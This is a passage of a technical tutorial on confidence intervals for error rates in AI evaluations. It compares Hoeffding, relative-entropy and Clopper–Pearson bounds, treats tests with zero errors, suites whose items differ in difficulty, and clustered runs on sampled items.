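A run scored 0 or 1 with error probability p_j has the moment generating function 1 − p_j + p_j eᵘ. For a partial-credit score with the same mean, this expression is an upper limit. Hoeffding's lemma would now replace each factor with a ceiling that does not depend on p_j. The Chernoff–Cramér bound keeps the factors and combines them using the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means: the product of n positive numbers is at most the nth power of their average. The average of the factors is 1 − p + p eᵘ, so

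P(q ≥ a) ≤ exp(−nua) × (1 − p + p eᵘ)ⁿ.

The bound depends on the individual error probabilities only through their average, so it applies to a suite that mixes easy and hard items, as long as the runs are independent.

The last step is to choose u. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

eᵘ = a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a)).

With this choice, 1 − p + p eᵘ simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − a), and the right-hand side becomes exp(−n KL(a‖p)).

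Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the evaluator makes 300 runs. The relative entropy KL(0.05‖0.10) is 0.0167, so by the Chernoff–Cramér bound the chance of observing 5% or fewer errors is at most exp(−5.01), or 0.67%. Hoeffding's simpler bound gives 22%. If every run has the same 10% chance of error, the exact probability is 0.13%.

Hoeffding's simpler bound follows from this one through Pinsker's inequality, which for 0/1 scores is

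KL(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

To prove it, fix q and consider the difference between the two sides as a function of p. The difference is zero at p = q, and its derivative is

(p − q) × (1/(p(1 − p)) − 4).

Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore rises as p moves away from q in either direction, so it cannot be negative. When p is close to q, the relative entropy is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). This equals Hoeffding's exponent at p = 1/2, but at p = 0.05 it is more than five times as large.

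### The interval for 15 errors in 300 runs

To turn the bound into a confidence interval, the evaluator keeps every value of p that satisfies

KL(q‖p) ≤ ln(2/α)/n.

The interval misses the true error rate only if the observed rate is too far above or below it, and the bound limits the probability of each to α/2. No formula gives the endpoints directly, but a computer can find them by trial and error. With 15 errors in 300 runs and α = 0.05, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.0123. An error rate of 10% is outside the interval because KL(0.05‖0.10) is 0.0167, while 9% is inside because KL(0.05‖0.09) is 0.0115. Searching between these two rates gives an upper endpoint of 9.2%, and searching below 5% gives a lower endpoint of 2.3%.

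The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, replaces the bound with the exact binomial probability. Its upper endpoint is the error rate at which the chance of 15 or fewer errors in 300 runs is exactly 2.5%. Its lower endpoint is the rate at which the chance of 15 or more errors is exactly 2.5%. For x errors in n runs, the endpoints are quantiles of beta distributions, which are available in standard statistical software:

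lower endpoint = α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper endpoint = 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

The beta distribution appears because we can simulate a run by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and recording an error if it is below p. At least x errors occur exactly when the xth smallest of the n numbers is below p, and this xth smallest number has a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution. If x = 0, the lower endpoint is 0, and if x = n, the upper endpoint is 1.

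| Method | 95% interval for 15 errors in 300 runs | Width in points | Coverage when every run has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% to 12.8% | 12.8 | above 99.9999% |
| Relative entropy | 2.3% to 9.2% | 6.9 | 99.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 2.8% to 8.1% | 5.3 | 96.7% |

With the same 300 runs, both of the other intervals show that the error rate is below 10%, which Hoeffding's could not. At an observed rate of 5%, the relative-entropy interval needs about 221 runs to exclude 10%, compared with 738 for Hoeffding's. Both of the narrower intervals also extend further above 5% than below it, because a system with a 9% error rate gives more variable results than one with a 2% error rate and is more likely to produce a count some distance from its average.

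The gain is much smaller for a single item with few runs. After one error in three runs, Hoeffding's interval for that item's error probability is 0 to 1. The relative-entropy interval is 0.004 to 0.94, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.008 to 0.91.

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that Clopper–Pearson intervals are never wider than Hoeffding's in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*. If the true error rate were the upper end of Hoeffding's interval, Hoeffding's bound would limit the chance of a count as low as the observed one to α/2. The Clopper–Pearson upper endpoint is the rate at which this chance equals α/2. Because the chance falls as the error rate rises, the Clopper–Pearson endpoint cannot be higher than Hoeffding's. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

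The argument applies to any valid tail bound, including the relative-entropy bound, so the Clopper–Pearson interval lies inside the relative-entropy interval. The relative-entropy interval lies inside Hoeffding's by Pinsker's inequality.

Kueffner and colleagues also measured how the choice of interval affects the number of samples needed. They estimated the chance of reaching a goal in models of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. One of their procedures needed on average 2.7 times as many samples as the best method for each model when it used Hoeffding intervals, and 1.6 times as many when it used Clopper–Pearson intervals.

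Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval to decide which answers a language model should give and which it should withhold. They measure the model's uncertainty on each test question and calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the answers below a given uncertainty threshold. They then choose the highest threshold that keeps this limit within the acceptable risk. They offer Hoeffding's inequality as a faster alternative for large jobs. However, speed is rarely a good reason to accept a wider interval, because the software that Abraham (2026) describes in *Exact, narrow and fast* takes only about 0.02 milliseconds per interval for pass-or-fail scores.

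The binomial calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of error, so using it for items of unequal difficulty requires a separate argument. The relative-entropy bound applies to such items without one.

### When a test finds no errors

Many safety tests find no errors. For example, an evaluator might send 100 harmful requests to a chatbot three times each and record a refusal every time. The observed error rate is 0, and the evaluator wants to know how high the true rate could still be.

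When q = 0, the relative entropy reduces to −ln(1 − p), and the bound becomes

P(no errors in n runs) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ.

If every run has error probability p, the right-hand side is the exact probability of a clean test, so the relative-entropy limit equals the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. If the error probabilities differ and p is their average, a clean test is less likely than (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is still valid for the average. For example, two runs are both clean with probability 90.25% if each has a 5% chance of error, and with probability 90% if one never fails and the other fails 10% of the time.

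Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α gives the upper limit

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 300 clean runs and α = 0.05, this is 0.99%. Hoeffding's one-sided limit is 7.1%.

The *rule of three* approximates this calculation by setting the 95% upper limit at 3/n after n runs without an error. At the exact limit, −n ln(1 − p) equals ln(1/0.05), or about 2.996. Since −ln(1 − p) is at least p, p is at most about 2.996/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for the upper end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 1.2% after 300 runs.

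| Runs without an error | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit | Hoeffding's 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 38.7% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 22.3% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 12.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 2.2% |

The rule slightly overstates the limit, so it is safe to use with any number of runs, but with three or fewer it gives 100% or more.

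Doubling the number of clean runs halves the exact limit but reduces Hoeffding's by only 29%. The difference is large at the low error rates that matter for safety. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs 2,995 clean runs with the exact limit and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's. Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that the best possible width of a confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when a test produces many errors and many successes, and in proportion to 1/n when it produces only a handful of either.

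A few errors raise the limit quickly. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for 300 runs.

| Errors in 300 runs | Hoeffding | Relative entropy | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 8.7% | 7.6% |

The first error raises the exact (Clopper–Pearson) limit by more than half, so an evaluator who finds one harmful response in 300 attempts can't rule out an error rate of 1.5%. The relative-entropy limit is no longer exact once an error occurs, but it stays within about 20% of the exact limit. Hoeffding's limit is more than three times the exact limit even after three errors.

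### Why the exponent cannot be improved

The relative-entropy bound still overstates the true tail probability. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 10%, the bound on the probability of 15 or fewer errors was 0.67%, about five times the exact value of 0.13%. We can find the source of this gap by comparing a system that errs on 10% of runs with one that errs on 5%.

Take any particular sequence of 300 results that contains 15 errors. Its probability for the first system is 0.10¹⁵ × 0.90²⁸⁵, and for the second 0.05¹⁵ × 0.95²⁸⁵. The ratio of the two is exactly exp(−300 × KL(0.05‖0.10)), which is the bound. Adding up all the sequences with 15 errors gives

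P(15 errors at a 10% rate) = exp(−300 × KL(0.05‖0.10)) × P(15 errors at a 5% rate).

The last factor is the probability that a system with a 5% error rate makes exactly 15 errors, which is 10.5%. Including the outcomes with fewer than 15 errors multiplies the total by 1.8. The true tail probability is therefore 0.105 × 1.8 = 0.19 times the bound.

The same identity shows that the exponent is the best possible. When nq is a whole number, a system with error rate q is more likely to make nq errors than any other number. There are n + 1 possible counts, so this one has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1). The tail probability for a system with error rate p is therefore at least exp(−n KL(q‖p))/(n + 1). Dividing by n + 1 matters less as n grows, because the exponential changes much faster. For fixed p and q, the logarithm of the tail probability divided by n approaches −KL(q‖p) (Cramér's theorem),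 so a bound with a larger exponent would eventually fall below the true probability.

Raghu Raj Bahadur and R. Ranga Rao calculated the remaining factor in 1960. For fixed p and q, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the example, quadrupling the test to 1,200 runs would reduce the factor from about a fifth to about a tenth.

The missing factor has a limited effect on a confidence interval because the endpoints move closer to the observed rate as n grows. At the example suite's upper endpoint of 9.2%, the exact chance of 15 or fewer errors is 0.5%, while the bound is 2.5%. In very large tests, the exact chance at the endpoint approaches 0.33%. When all runs have the same error probability, a nominal 95% relative-entropy interval therefore covers the true rate about 99.3% of the time in large samples, and it is about 39% wider than the normal interval. This extra width comes from using an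 exponential in the bound, but the relative-entropy interval avoids most of the width that Hoeffding's interval adds by assuming the largest possible variance.

The Chernoff–Cramér interval adapts to the variance of 0/1 scores, but Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) note in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that it does not adapt to scores with the same mean and lower variance. If a grader gives partial credit and every score falls between 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is at most 0.01, but at a mean of 0.5 the bound still allows for a variance of 0.25.

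### Recovering part of the missing factor

For independent runs with identical error probabilities, the Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the loss by using exact probabilities. The problem is harder when error probabilities differ between runs or scores can fall between 0 and 1. Pelekis and colleagues state the general question: given the expected value of each score, what is the largest possible chance that the total reaches a certain level? In 2015 they knew of no complete answer.

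Talagrand (1995), in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*, showed that part of the factor can be restored in this general setting. The result multiplies the relative-entropy bound by a term that behaves like the Bahadur–Rao factor, plus a correction of K/√(np(1 − p)), where K is an unknown constant that does not depend on the data. With 300 runs and an error rate of 9%, √(np(1 − p)) is about 5, so the correction is about K/5, and there would be no improvement if K were 5 or more. The theorem therefore shows how much the bound could be improved but does not give an evaluator a number to report.

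Pelekis and colleagues obtain a smaller improvement with explicit constants, but it applies only when the odds of the observed rate are at least e ≈ 2.72 times the odds of the candidate rate. That ratio is 2.2 at the lower endpoint of the relative-entropy interval for the example suite, so their result does not narrow the interval there.

The most practical of these results compares the unknown distribution with a binomial one. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, proved that for independent scores between 0 and 1 with average expected value p, and for any whole number x,

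P(total score ≥ x) ≤ e × P(B ≥ x),

where B is the number of errors in n independent runs that all have error probability p. An evaluator can therefore use exact binomial probabilities for runs of unequal difficulty, provided that the allowed tail probability is divided by 2.72. For 15 errors in 300 runs, this means using 0.92% in each tail instead of 2.5%. The resulting 95% interval is 2.5% to 8.8%, which lies between the relative-entropy and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

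Bentkus went beyond Hoeffding's argument by replacing the exponential in Markov's inequality with functions that are zero up to some point and then rise linearly. Hoeffding's bound is a product of one factor per run, and Bentkus shows that no other bound of this form is better. Bentkus's theorem also covers some sequences in which each score depends on earlier ones, and there the constant in its bound cannot be lower than 2. Bentkus describes finding the best constant for independent scores as a very difficult problem.

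When the error count x is well above its average np, Pelekis and colleagues replace Bentkus's constant with a smaller factor, x(1 − p)/(x − np). This factor is 1.8 for 15 errors at a candidate rate of 2.3%. When x is close to np, the factor becomes very large, so Bentkus's constant is the better choice.

### Why exact intervals still cover too often

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, usually has coverage above the stated level because the number of errors is a whole number. In the table for 300 runs, its coverage at a 5% error rate was 96.7%.

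A test with n runs has only n + 1 possible results, and so only n + 1 intervals. The coverage jumps whenever the true error rate crosses an endpoint of one of these intervals. Voráček concludes that a one-sided limit can have exactly the stated coverage for at most n + 1 values of the true rate. At all other values, a valid limit must have higher coverage than stated.

The effect is strongest with few runs. Three runs of a single item can produce only four intervals:

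| Errors in three runs | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.008 to 0.906 |
| 2 | 0.094 to 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.292 to 1 |

If the item's error probability is between 0.292 and 0.708, inclusive, all four intervals contain it, so the coverage is 100%. Outside this range, the interval can miss in only one direction, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. The coverage of this 95% interval is therefore never below 97.5%.

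The same problem occurs at low error rates, even in much larger tests. With 300 runs, the smallest possible one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.99%, which results when there are no errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the limit is therefore never too low. Any method that depends only on the number of errors must be this cautious, because a smaller limit after an error-free test would be too low more than 5% of the time for systems with an error rate just below 0.99%.

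Two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals can be shortened somewhat, because the method reserves 2.5% for each tail even when one tail cannot use its share. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reviews two alternatives that keep the coverage guarantee. The Blyth–Still–Casella method shortens the interval by dividing the 5% unequally between the tails. The Blaker interval is also often shorter than Clopper–Pearson, but the set of error rates it accepts can have gaps.

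Randomisation removes the excess coverage. Voráček describes a version of the Clopper–Pearson limit that uses a random number, drawn after the test, to interpolate between neighbouring results. Its coverage is exactly 95%, and no other valid interval is less likely to include a wrong value on the side the limit is meant to exclude. But the result is hard to use in a safety report because two evaluators with identical data would report different limits. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit could be 0.99%, 0.76% or, one time in twenty, 0, depending only on the random draw.

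Norbert Gaffke proposed an interval, which Ming and colleagues examined, that extends the exact Clopper–Pearson interval to partial-credit scores. The two are identical when all scores are 0 or 1. The upper endpoint of Gaffke's interval is the 97.5% quantile of a random weighted average of the n observed scores and one imaginary score of 1. The weights are the lengths of the n + 1 pieces made by cutting the range from 0 to 1 at n random points. For the lower endpoint, the imaginary score is 0 and the quantile is 2.5%.

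Abraham calculated the coverage of this interval for scores of 0, ½ and 1 by listing every possible outcome. The table gives the lowest coverage and the average width over 3,321 combinations of probabilities for the three scores.

| Runs | Gaffke: lowest coverage | Gaffke: average width | Hoeffding: lowest coverage | Hoeffding: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.6% | 0.65 | 99.1% | 0.88 |
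| 10 | 96.3% | 0.47 | 99.2% | 0.73 |
| 30 | 95.4% | 0.27 | 99.1% | 0.47 |

With 30 runs, the lowest coverage of Gaffke's interval is already close to 95%, while Hoeffding's remains above 99%. These calculations assume that all scores come from the same distribution, as they do in repeated runs of one item.

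## A fixed list of items of unequal difficulty

The Clopper–Pearson interval for 15 errors in 300 runs, 2.8% to 8.1%, is calculated as if every run had the same chance of error. Real suites don't meet this condition. In the example suite, three items failed on every run and 93 never failed.

Let p̄ be the fixed-list error rate, and suppose that every item gets k runs and that all N runs are independent. Each run is a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 if the run is an error and 0 otherwise, with a probability of error that differs from item to item. The total number of errors, S, then has a Poisson binomial distribution, which is the ordinary binomial distribution when all the probabilities are equal. The expected value of S is Np̄, so the observed error rate, S/N, equals p̄ on average however much the items differ.

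Hoeffding's bound and the relative-entropy bound allow for unequal error probabilities, so both intervals are valid for the fixed-list error rate when an evaluator pools all N runs. Ye points out that they are wider than necessary when the items differ in difficulty.

The evaluator doesn't need to model how difficulty varies, which helps because such models can be badly wrong. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports three runs on each of about 19,500 task configurations. About 68% failed every time and about 32% succeeded every time, so almost none had mixed results. To simulate further runs, the paper draws a success probability for each always-failing configuration from a beta distribution with a mean of 12.5%, a standard choice when little is known. Under that model, about 28% of these configurations would succeed at least once in three fresh runs, a far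 larger share than the real data suggest.

### Unequal difficulty reduces the variance

A run on item i has variance p_i(1 − p_i). Since the runs are independent, the variance of the observed rate q is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over the items, divided by N. That average equals p̄ minus the average of p_i², and the average of p_i² is p̄² + Var(p_i), where Var(p_i) is the average squared distance of the item probabilities from p̄. Therefore

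Var(q) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p_i)]/N.

The first term is the binomial formula. The second term reduces the variance whenever the items differ in difficulty, so the observed rate varies most when all items are equally difficult.

If an evaluator picked an item at random before every run, each run would have an error probability of exactly p̄, and the error count would be binomial. Some of the variation would come from how often the hard items came up. Giving every item exactly k runs removes that part, which is Var(p_i)/N. *The Poisson binomial distribution* (Tang and Tang, 2019) compares this with survey sampling, where taking a set number of people from each community gives steadier results than sampling everyone from one group.

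Suppose three items in the example suite always fail, four fail half the time and 93 never fail. The fixed-list error rate is 5%. The total error count is 9 plus the number of heads in 12 fair coin flips, so it lies between 9 and 21. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains 5% for every count in this range, so its coverage is 100%, compared with 96.7% when every run has a 5% chance of error.

The evaluator can estimate the true variance from the repeated runs. Two runs on item i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so half the observed share of disagreeing pairs is an unbiased estimate of p_i(1 − p_i). An item with one or two errors in three runs has two disagreeing pairs out of three, which gives an estimate of 1/3. All other items give 0. With four mixed items out of 100, the average is 0.0133, and the estimated standard error of q is

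√(0.0133/300) = 0.0067.

The equal-difficulty formula gives √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 0.0126, which is 1.9 times as large. However, the smaller figure is quite uncertain because it depends on only four mixed items.

A pooled interval is 1/√(1 − ρ) times as wide as one based on the variance for the fixed items, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of p̄(1 − p̄) that Var(p_i) makes up. The more the errors cluster on particular items, the wider the pooled interval is than it needs to be. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the pooled interval for Gemini 3 Flash (ρ = 0.59) was 1.55 times as wide as one based on the estimated variance, and the pooled interval for Qwen-Turbo (ρ = 0.95) was 4.5 times as wide.

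Pooling overstates the standard error much less on suites where most items give mixed results. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that use scientific simulators, includes four runs of one GPT-5.1 configuration. The model got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and the other 118 right in some runs and wrong in others. The pooled standard error is about 13% to 30% too large, depending on how many of those 118 the model got right once, twice or three times.

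Zhou and colleagues tested coverage by simulating 1,000 data sets for each of three models, with item probabilities drawn from beta distributions fitted to the real results. A nominal 95% pooled Wilson interval, a normal approximation that recalculates the variance for each candidate rate, contained the fixed-list rate in 99.6% to 100% of the data sets. The narrower normal interval based on the estimated variance contained it in only 91.3% to 94.5%, so an evaluator who substitutes the smaller standard error loses the coverage guarantee.

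*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar simulation for mathematics problems, with four runs per question and the benchmark held fixed. Coverage was 98.8% for the Wilson interval and 96.0% for the textbook normal interval on pooled runs. The textbook interval's near-ideal figure summarises many pairs of models and benchmarks, and the interval can still fail at low error rates.

### Hoeffding's theorem of 1956

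The lower variance does not prove that the Clopper–Pearson interval has at least its nominal coverage, because the interval depends on tail probabilities, and a distribution with a smaller variance can still have a larger tail probability at some points. Suppose one item always fails, another never does, and each is run once. There is always exactly one error, so the chance of at least one is 100%. If each item instead failed half the time, the average error probability would be the same, but the chance of at least one error would be 75%.

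Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, showed where such reversals can occur. Let B be the number of errors in N independent runs that all have error probability p̄. In the form that Tang and Tang give, the theorem implies

P(S ≤ c) ≤ P(B ≤ c) for every whole number c ≤ Np̄ − 1

P(S ≥ c) ≤ P(B ≥ c) for every whole number c ≥ Np̄ + 1.

Unequal difficulty therefore makes a tail less likely, or leaves its probability unchanged, if the tail begins at least one error away from the expected count. In the two-item case the expected count is 1, so the second inequality applies only to tails that start at two or more errors.

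The proof changes the error probabilities of two runs at a time, a and b, while keeping a + b and all other runs' probabilities fixed. The chance that both runs fail is ab, the chance that exactly one fails is a + b − 2ab, and the chance that neither fails is 1 − a − b + ab. The probability of any event that depends only on the total count is therefore a constant plus a multiple of ab. The product ab is largest when a = b and smallest when one of them is 0 or 1.

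Repeating this for every pair shows that, for a given average, the largest and smallest possible tail probabilities both occur in suites where some runs always fail, some never fail, and the rest share a single error probability. The number of failures among the rest is binomial, so Hoeffding only had to compare binomial distributions with different numbers of runs.

### When the Clopper–Pearson interval survives

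A Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a candidate rate p when the observed count lies in a tail whose binomial probability is small enough. If this tail begins at least one error away from Np, Hoeffding's theorem guarantees that its probability for a suite of unequal items with average p is no larger than the binomial probability. One of the methods Ye compares for fixed benchmarks uses exact binomial tails where this condition holds and the relative-entropy bound where it fails.

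Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, settled the remaining cases by proving that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for the average of any list of probabilities, with any number of runs, at every confidence level of 50% or more. The interval of 2.8% to 8.1% is therefore a valid 95% interval for the example suite's fixed-list error rate, even though the items differ greatly in difficulty.

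For pass-or-fail runs, this result makes Bentkus's wider interval of 2.5% to 8.8% unnecessary. An evaluator with partial-credit scores can still use Bentkus's theorem, or can randomly round each score to 0 or 1, so that a score of 0.4 becomes 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The rounded scores are independent Bernoulli variables with the same average, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to them, but the rounding adds noise and makes the interval depend on a random draw.

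One-sided upper limits, which matter most in safety testing, are also valid at 95% confidence in nearly every case. The limits of 0.99% for no errors in 300 runs and 7.6% for 15 errors need no correction. An upper limit can be invalid only when all runs but one are errors, which can reduce coverage only for a system that fails almost every time.

Other exact intervals may not have the same property. Sterne's interval excludes a candidate error rate only if the observed count is among the least likely counts under that rate, which together have a probability of at most 5%. This interval is valid when all runs have the same error probability, but Mattner and Tasto show that it can fail with just two runs whose error probabilities differ. An evaluator who wants to replace Clopper–Pearson with a shorter exact interval, such as Blaker's, therefore needs a separate proof that it is valid for items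 of unequal difficulty.

### The lower limit after exactly one error

An evaluator can use a one-sided lower limit to show that a system fails at least some fraction of the time. After one error in N runs, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), the error rate at which the chance of seeing any error is α. When items differ in difficulty, this limit can be too high.

Mattner and Tasto's counterexample needs only two runs, one on each of two items. At α = 0.05, the lower limit is 0 after no errors, 1 − √0.95 (about 2.532%) after one error, and higher after two. If both items have an error probability of exactly 1 − √0.95, the chance of no errors is 95%, and the interval then contains the true rate. After any error, the interval contains only rates above the true one, so the coverage is exactly 95%.

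If the probabilities are instead 1.532% and 3.532%, their average is still 2.532%, but the chance of no errors is 0.98468 × 0.96468, or 94.99%. With probabilities of 0% and 5.064%, that chance falls to 94.94%. The interval still misses whenever there is an error, so its coverage is below the stated level in both cases.

With one run on each of N items, coverage is lowest when a single item accounts for all the errors. It is then

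1 − N(1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)).

For 300 items at α = 0.05, the lowest coverage is 94.87%, almost equal to its large-N limit of 1 + ln 0.95. Repeating the items reduces the shortfall, because each item's probability then applies to several runs. With three runs on each of 100 items, the lowest coverage is 94.96%. The shortfall is larger at lower confidence levels, and a nominal 80% limit can have coverage as low as 77.7%.

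Hoeffding's theorem does not rule this out because it requires the count to be at least 1 away from its expected value. When the true rate equals the lower limit for one error in 300 runs, the expected number of errors is 0.051, so the observed count of one is only 0.949 above it. At the lower limit for two errors, the expected number is 0.36 and the distance is 1.64, so the theorem applies.

Using α/N as the lower limit after exactly one error fixes the problem. If the average error probability is at most α/N, the expected number of errors in N runs is at most α. The probability of at least one error is no greater than that expected number, so the new limit is too high with probability at most α. For 300 runs, the limit changes from 0.0171% to 0.0167%. After two or more errors, the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid at any confidence level of 75% or more.

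The correction hardly changes any reported number, but the mistake was common. R. A. Agnew pointed out the problem in 1974, yet Mattner and Tasto found later papers that claimed the one-sided limits were valid, including a 1979 study of cancer immunotherapy and a 2010 report on biometric data. They trace the error to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's 1956 paper. They also show that the lower limit can fail for samples drawn without replacement from a finite set of outcomes, which is how an evaluator estimates a recorded-grid score.

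The two-sided interval avoids the problem because it allows a 2.5% chance of error in each tail. When the true rate is low enough to cause the failure, the upper end of the interval is never below the true rate, so the lower end can miss slightly more than 2.5% of the time without the total exceeding 5%. The lower end misses at most 2.54% of the time, so the interval's coverage is at least 97.46%. The published proof claims at least 97.5% here, which is slightly too high, but the theorem needs only 95%.

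### The best limit based on the total count

Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability of independent Bernoulli*, combine these cases in one formula. After x errors in N runs, the lower limit at confidence 1 − α is

0, if x = 0

x/N − (1 − α)/(N(1 − α\*)), if x > 0 and α ≥ α\*

the α quantile of Beta(x, N − x + 1), if x > 0 and α ≤ α\*.

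Here α\* is the probability of at least x errors in N runs that each have error probability (x − 1)/N. After one error, α\* is 0 and the second line simplifies to α/N. After two or more errors, α\* is at least 1/4, so at 95% confidence the third line, the Clopper–Pearson limit, applies. To get an upper limit on the error rate, the evaluator applies the formula to the number of successes and subtracts the result from 1.

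For 15 errors in 300 runs, the 95% lower limit is 3.1%. The improvement over Hoeffding's bound is clearest with few errors. After one error in 20 runs, the formula gives 0.25%, while Hoeffding's lower limit is 0. After 10 errors in 100 runs, it gives 5.5%, while Hoeffding's limit is still 0 unless the confidence level is below about 86%.

At confidence levels of 75% or more, the formula gives the highest valid lower limit for every count, among limits that depend only on the total count and never decrease as it rises. R. J. Buehler introduced this kind of optimality in 1957. At lower confidence levels the formula is still valid, but finding the best limit can require a search over up to N + 1 cases.

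No such rule can do better. Suppose another rule gives a higher limit y after x errors. Its limits after more than x errors must also be at least y, so if a suite's average error probability is just below y, the rule is wrong whenever x or more errors occur. Hoeffding's theorem gives the largest probability of x or more errors that any suite with a given average can have. Because y is above the formula's limit, we can choose an average just below y and individual error probabilities that make this probability exceed α, so the other rule would be wrong more often than allowed.

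This optimality applies only to rules that ignore which items failed. Under these rules, fifteen errors give the same limits whether they all fall on seven items, as in the example, or on fifteen different ones. The proof also allows every run to have its own error probability, whereas repeated runs on one item share a probability. With three runs on each of 100 items, the lower limit after one error could safely rise from 0.01667% to 0.01695%, which makes no practical difference. Using the pattern of agreement between runs could narrow the interval much more, because that pattern carries information about the variance.

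Pooling also requires the same number of runs on every item. If some runs crash and the evaluator drops them, the pooled interval covers an average that weights each item by its number of remaining runs. If runs on difficult items crash more often, this average can be well below the fixed-list error rate. The evaluator can restore equal weights by averaging the item means, then compute the interval with the version of Hoeffding's bound for scores with different ranges. This works as long as every item has at least one remaining run and, within each item, crashes do not depend on whether a run would have failed.

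### Items outside the list

The interval of 2.8% to 8.1% describes the average over these 100 items, under the prompts, tools and settings of the test. More runs would narrow it but would not show how the system performs on other items.

Ye notes that broad questions, such as whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, are usually about a population of tasks rather than a particular list.

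## When the items are a sample, or runs depend on each other

To estimate how often a system fails on a wider population of tasks, an evaluator must treat the items as random draws. Let μ be the population error rate, and suppose the evaluator draws m items independently from the population and makes k runs on each. The observed error rate q still equals μ on average, but the N = mk runs are no longer independent observations.

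When items are sampled at random, runs on the same item depend on each other because they share its error probability. If half the items in a population always fail and the other half always pass, the first run on a randomly drawn item has a 50% chance of ending in an error. If it does, the item is one that always fails, so the second run will fail too and adds no information about μ. In real suites the dependence is weaker, but an error on the first run still makes an error on the second more likely, because it suggests that the item is hard. On a fixed list, each item's error probability is a constant, so one run's result doesn't change the chances for the next.

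### Two sources of variance

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the standard approach to this problem into language-model evaluation. It treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population", so the variance of the score has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in the model's answers.

For a given item, the mean of k independent runs has expected value p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. When the item is itself a random draw, the law of total variance adds the variance of the expected values to the average of the variances:

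Var(item mean) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/k.

The score is the average of m independent item means, so

Var(q) = Var(p_i)/m + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(mk).

Adding items reduces both terms, but adding runs per item reduces only the second. In Miller's example, error probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p_i) is 1/12 and the average within-item variance is 1/6. Going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repetition helped much less on the LeetCode problems of Zhou and colleagues, where most items either nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the intervals by 2% to 23%, depending on the model.

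In the example suite, the 100 item means have a variance of 0.0390. The average within-item variance of 0.0133 contributes 0.0133/3 = 0.0044 of that total, and differences between items contribute the remaining 0.0346. The standard error for the population error rate is therefore √(0.0390/100), or 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the fixed list and 1.3 points from the formula that treats all 300 runs as independent.

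The variance can also be written with the population's intraclass correlation ρ:

Var(q) = μ(1 − μ)/N × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. With three runs per item and ρ = 0.72, it is 2.44, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 123 independent ones. Even unlimited runs on the same 100 items would be equivalent to only 100/0.72, or about 139, independent runs.

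### How pooled intervals fail

Miller warns that a standard error computed from all the pooled answers is inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right value as the data grow. Hoeffding's interval has the same problem when an evaluator sets n = N. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 items from the population of always-failing and always-passing items. The observed error rate is then the share of failing items among those 100, however many runs the evaluator makes. The pooled interval contains the true rate of 50% only if this share is within one half-width of 50%.

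| Runs per item | Half-width of the pooled 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 99.3% |
| 2 | 9.6 points | 94.3% |
| 3 | 7.8 points | 86.7% |
| 5 | 6.1 points | 80.7% |
| 10 | 4.3 points | 63.2% |

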